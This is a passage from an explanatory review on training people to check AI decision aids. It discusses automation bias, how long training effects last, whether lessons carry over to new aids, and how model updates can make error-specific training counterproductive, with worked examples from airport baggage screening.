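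To measure the effect of such a course, researchers would have to give right and wrong suggestions to both trained and untrained physicians. Suppose wrong suggestions lowered untrained physicians' scores by 20 points but trained physicians' scores by only 12, a benefit of 8 points. If the course also reduced the gain from right suggestions by 3 points, it would lower physicians' average score whenever more than about 73% of suggestions were right.

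The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow automation uncritically. The results of the spacecraft experiments are somewhat more hopeful. Seeing a failure made people much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, though some who had seen one still did.

### Retention, new aids and updates

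Most of these experiments tested people soon after training. Reichenbach and colleagues followed their participants for two hours, and participants in Stringham and colleagues' study finished within 75 minutes. Airports need to know how screeners will behave months later, after the aid has been right about thousands of bags. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that research hasn't yet established how checking an AI during practice helps people later apply what they learned.

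Occasional refresher training might help. Employers could see when it is needed by including some of the aid's errors among the test cases described earlier, which would also give people recent experience of the aid failing.

Some lessons should transfer to a new aid better than others. The rule for weighing confidence applies to any aid whose accuracy users know, but a list of one model's weaknesses may be useless for the next. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study didn't carry their caution over from one function of an aid to another, so they might not have carried it to a different aid either.

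People also have to notice when a rule they have already learned applies. *Verification Learning Theory* cites evidence that they seldom do so unprompted, although people have successfully applied a statistical rule they learned in one field to problems in another. Trainers could have people practice the same rule with several aids of different accuracy, so that they don't associate it with a single aid.

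Training about specific errors loses the most value when a model is updated. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five kinds of problem that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong at least a third of the time, which together accounted for 38% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a later model, they found only one such kind, which accounted for 11%. Someone trained on the older model would avoid using the newer one on problems it now solved reliably, and most of the newer model's errors would not fit any pattern they could learn.

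Training can leave people less accurate than untrained users if the aid later changes. In the baggage example, learning to judge cluttered bags on their own raised a screener's overall accuracy from 93.2% to 96.0%. Suppose an update then raises the aid's accuracy on cluttered bags from 70% to 95%. Untrained screeners who always agree with the aid would now be right 98.2% of the time, while the trained screener would stay at 96.0% until taught the new pattern.
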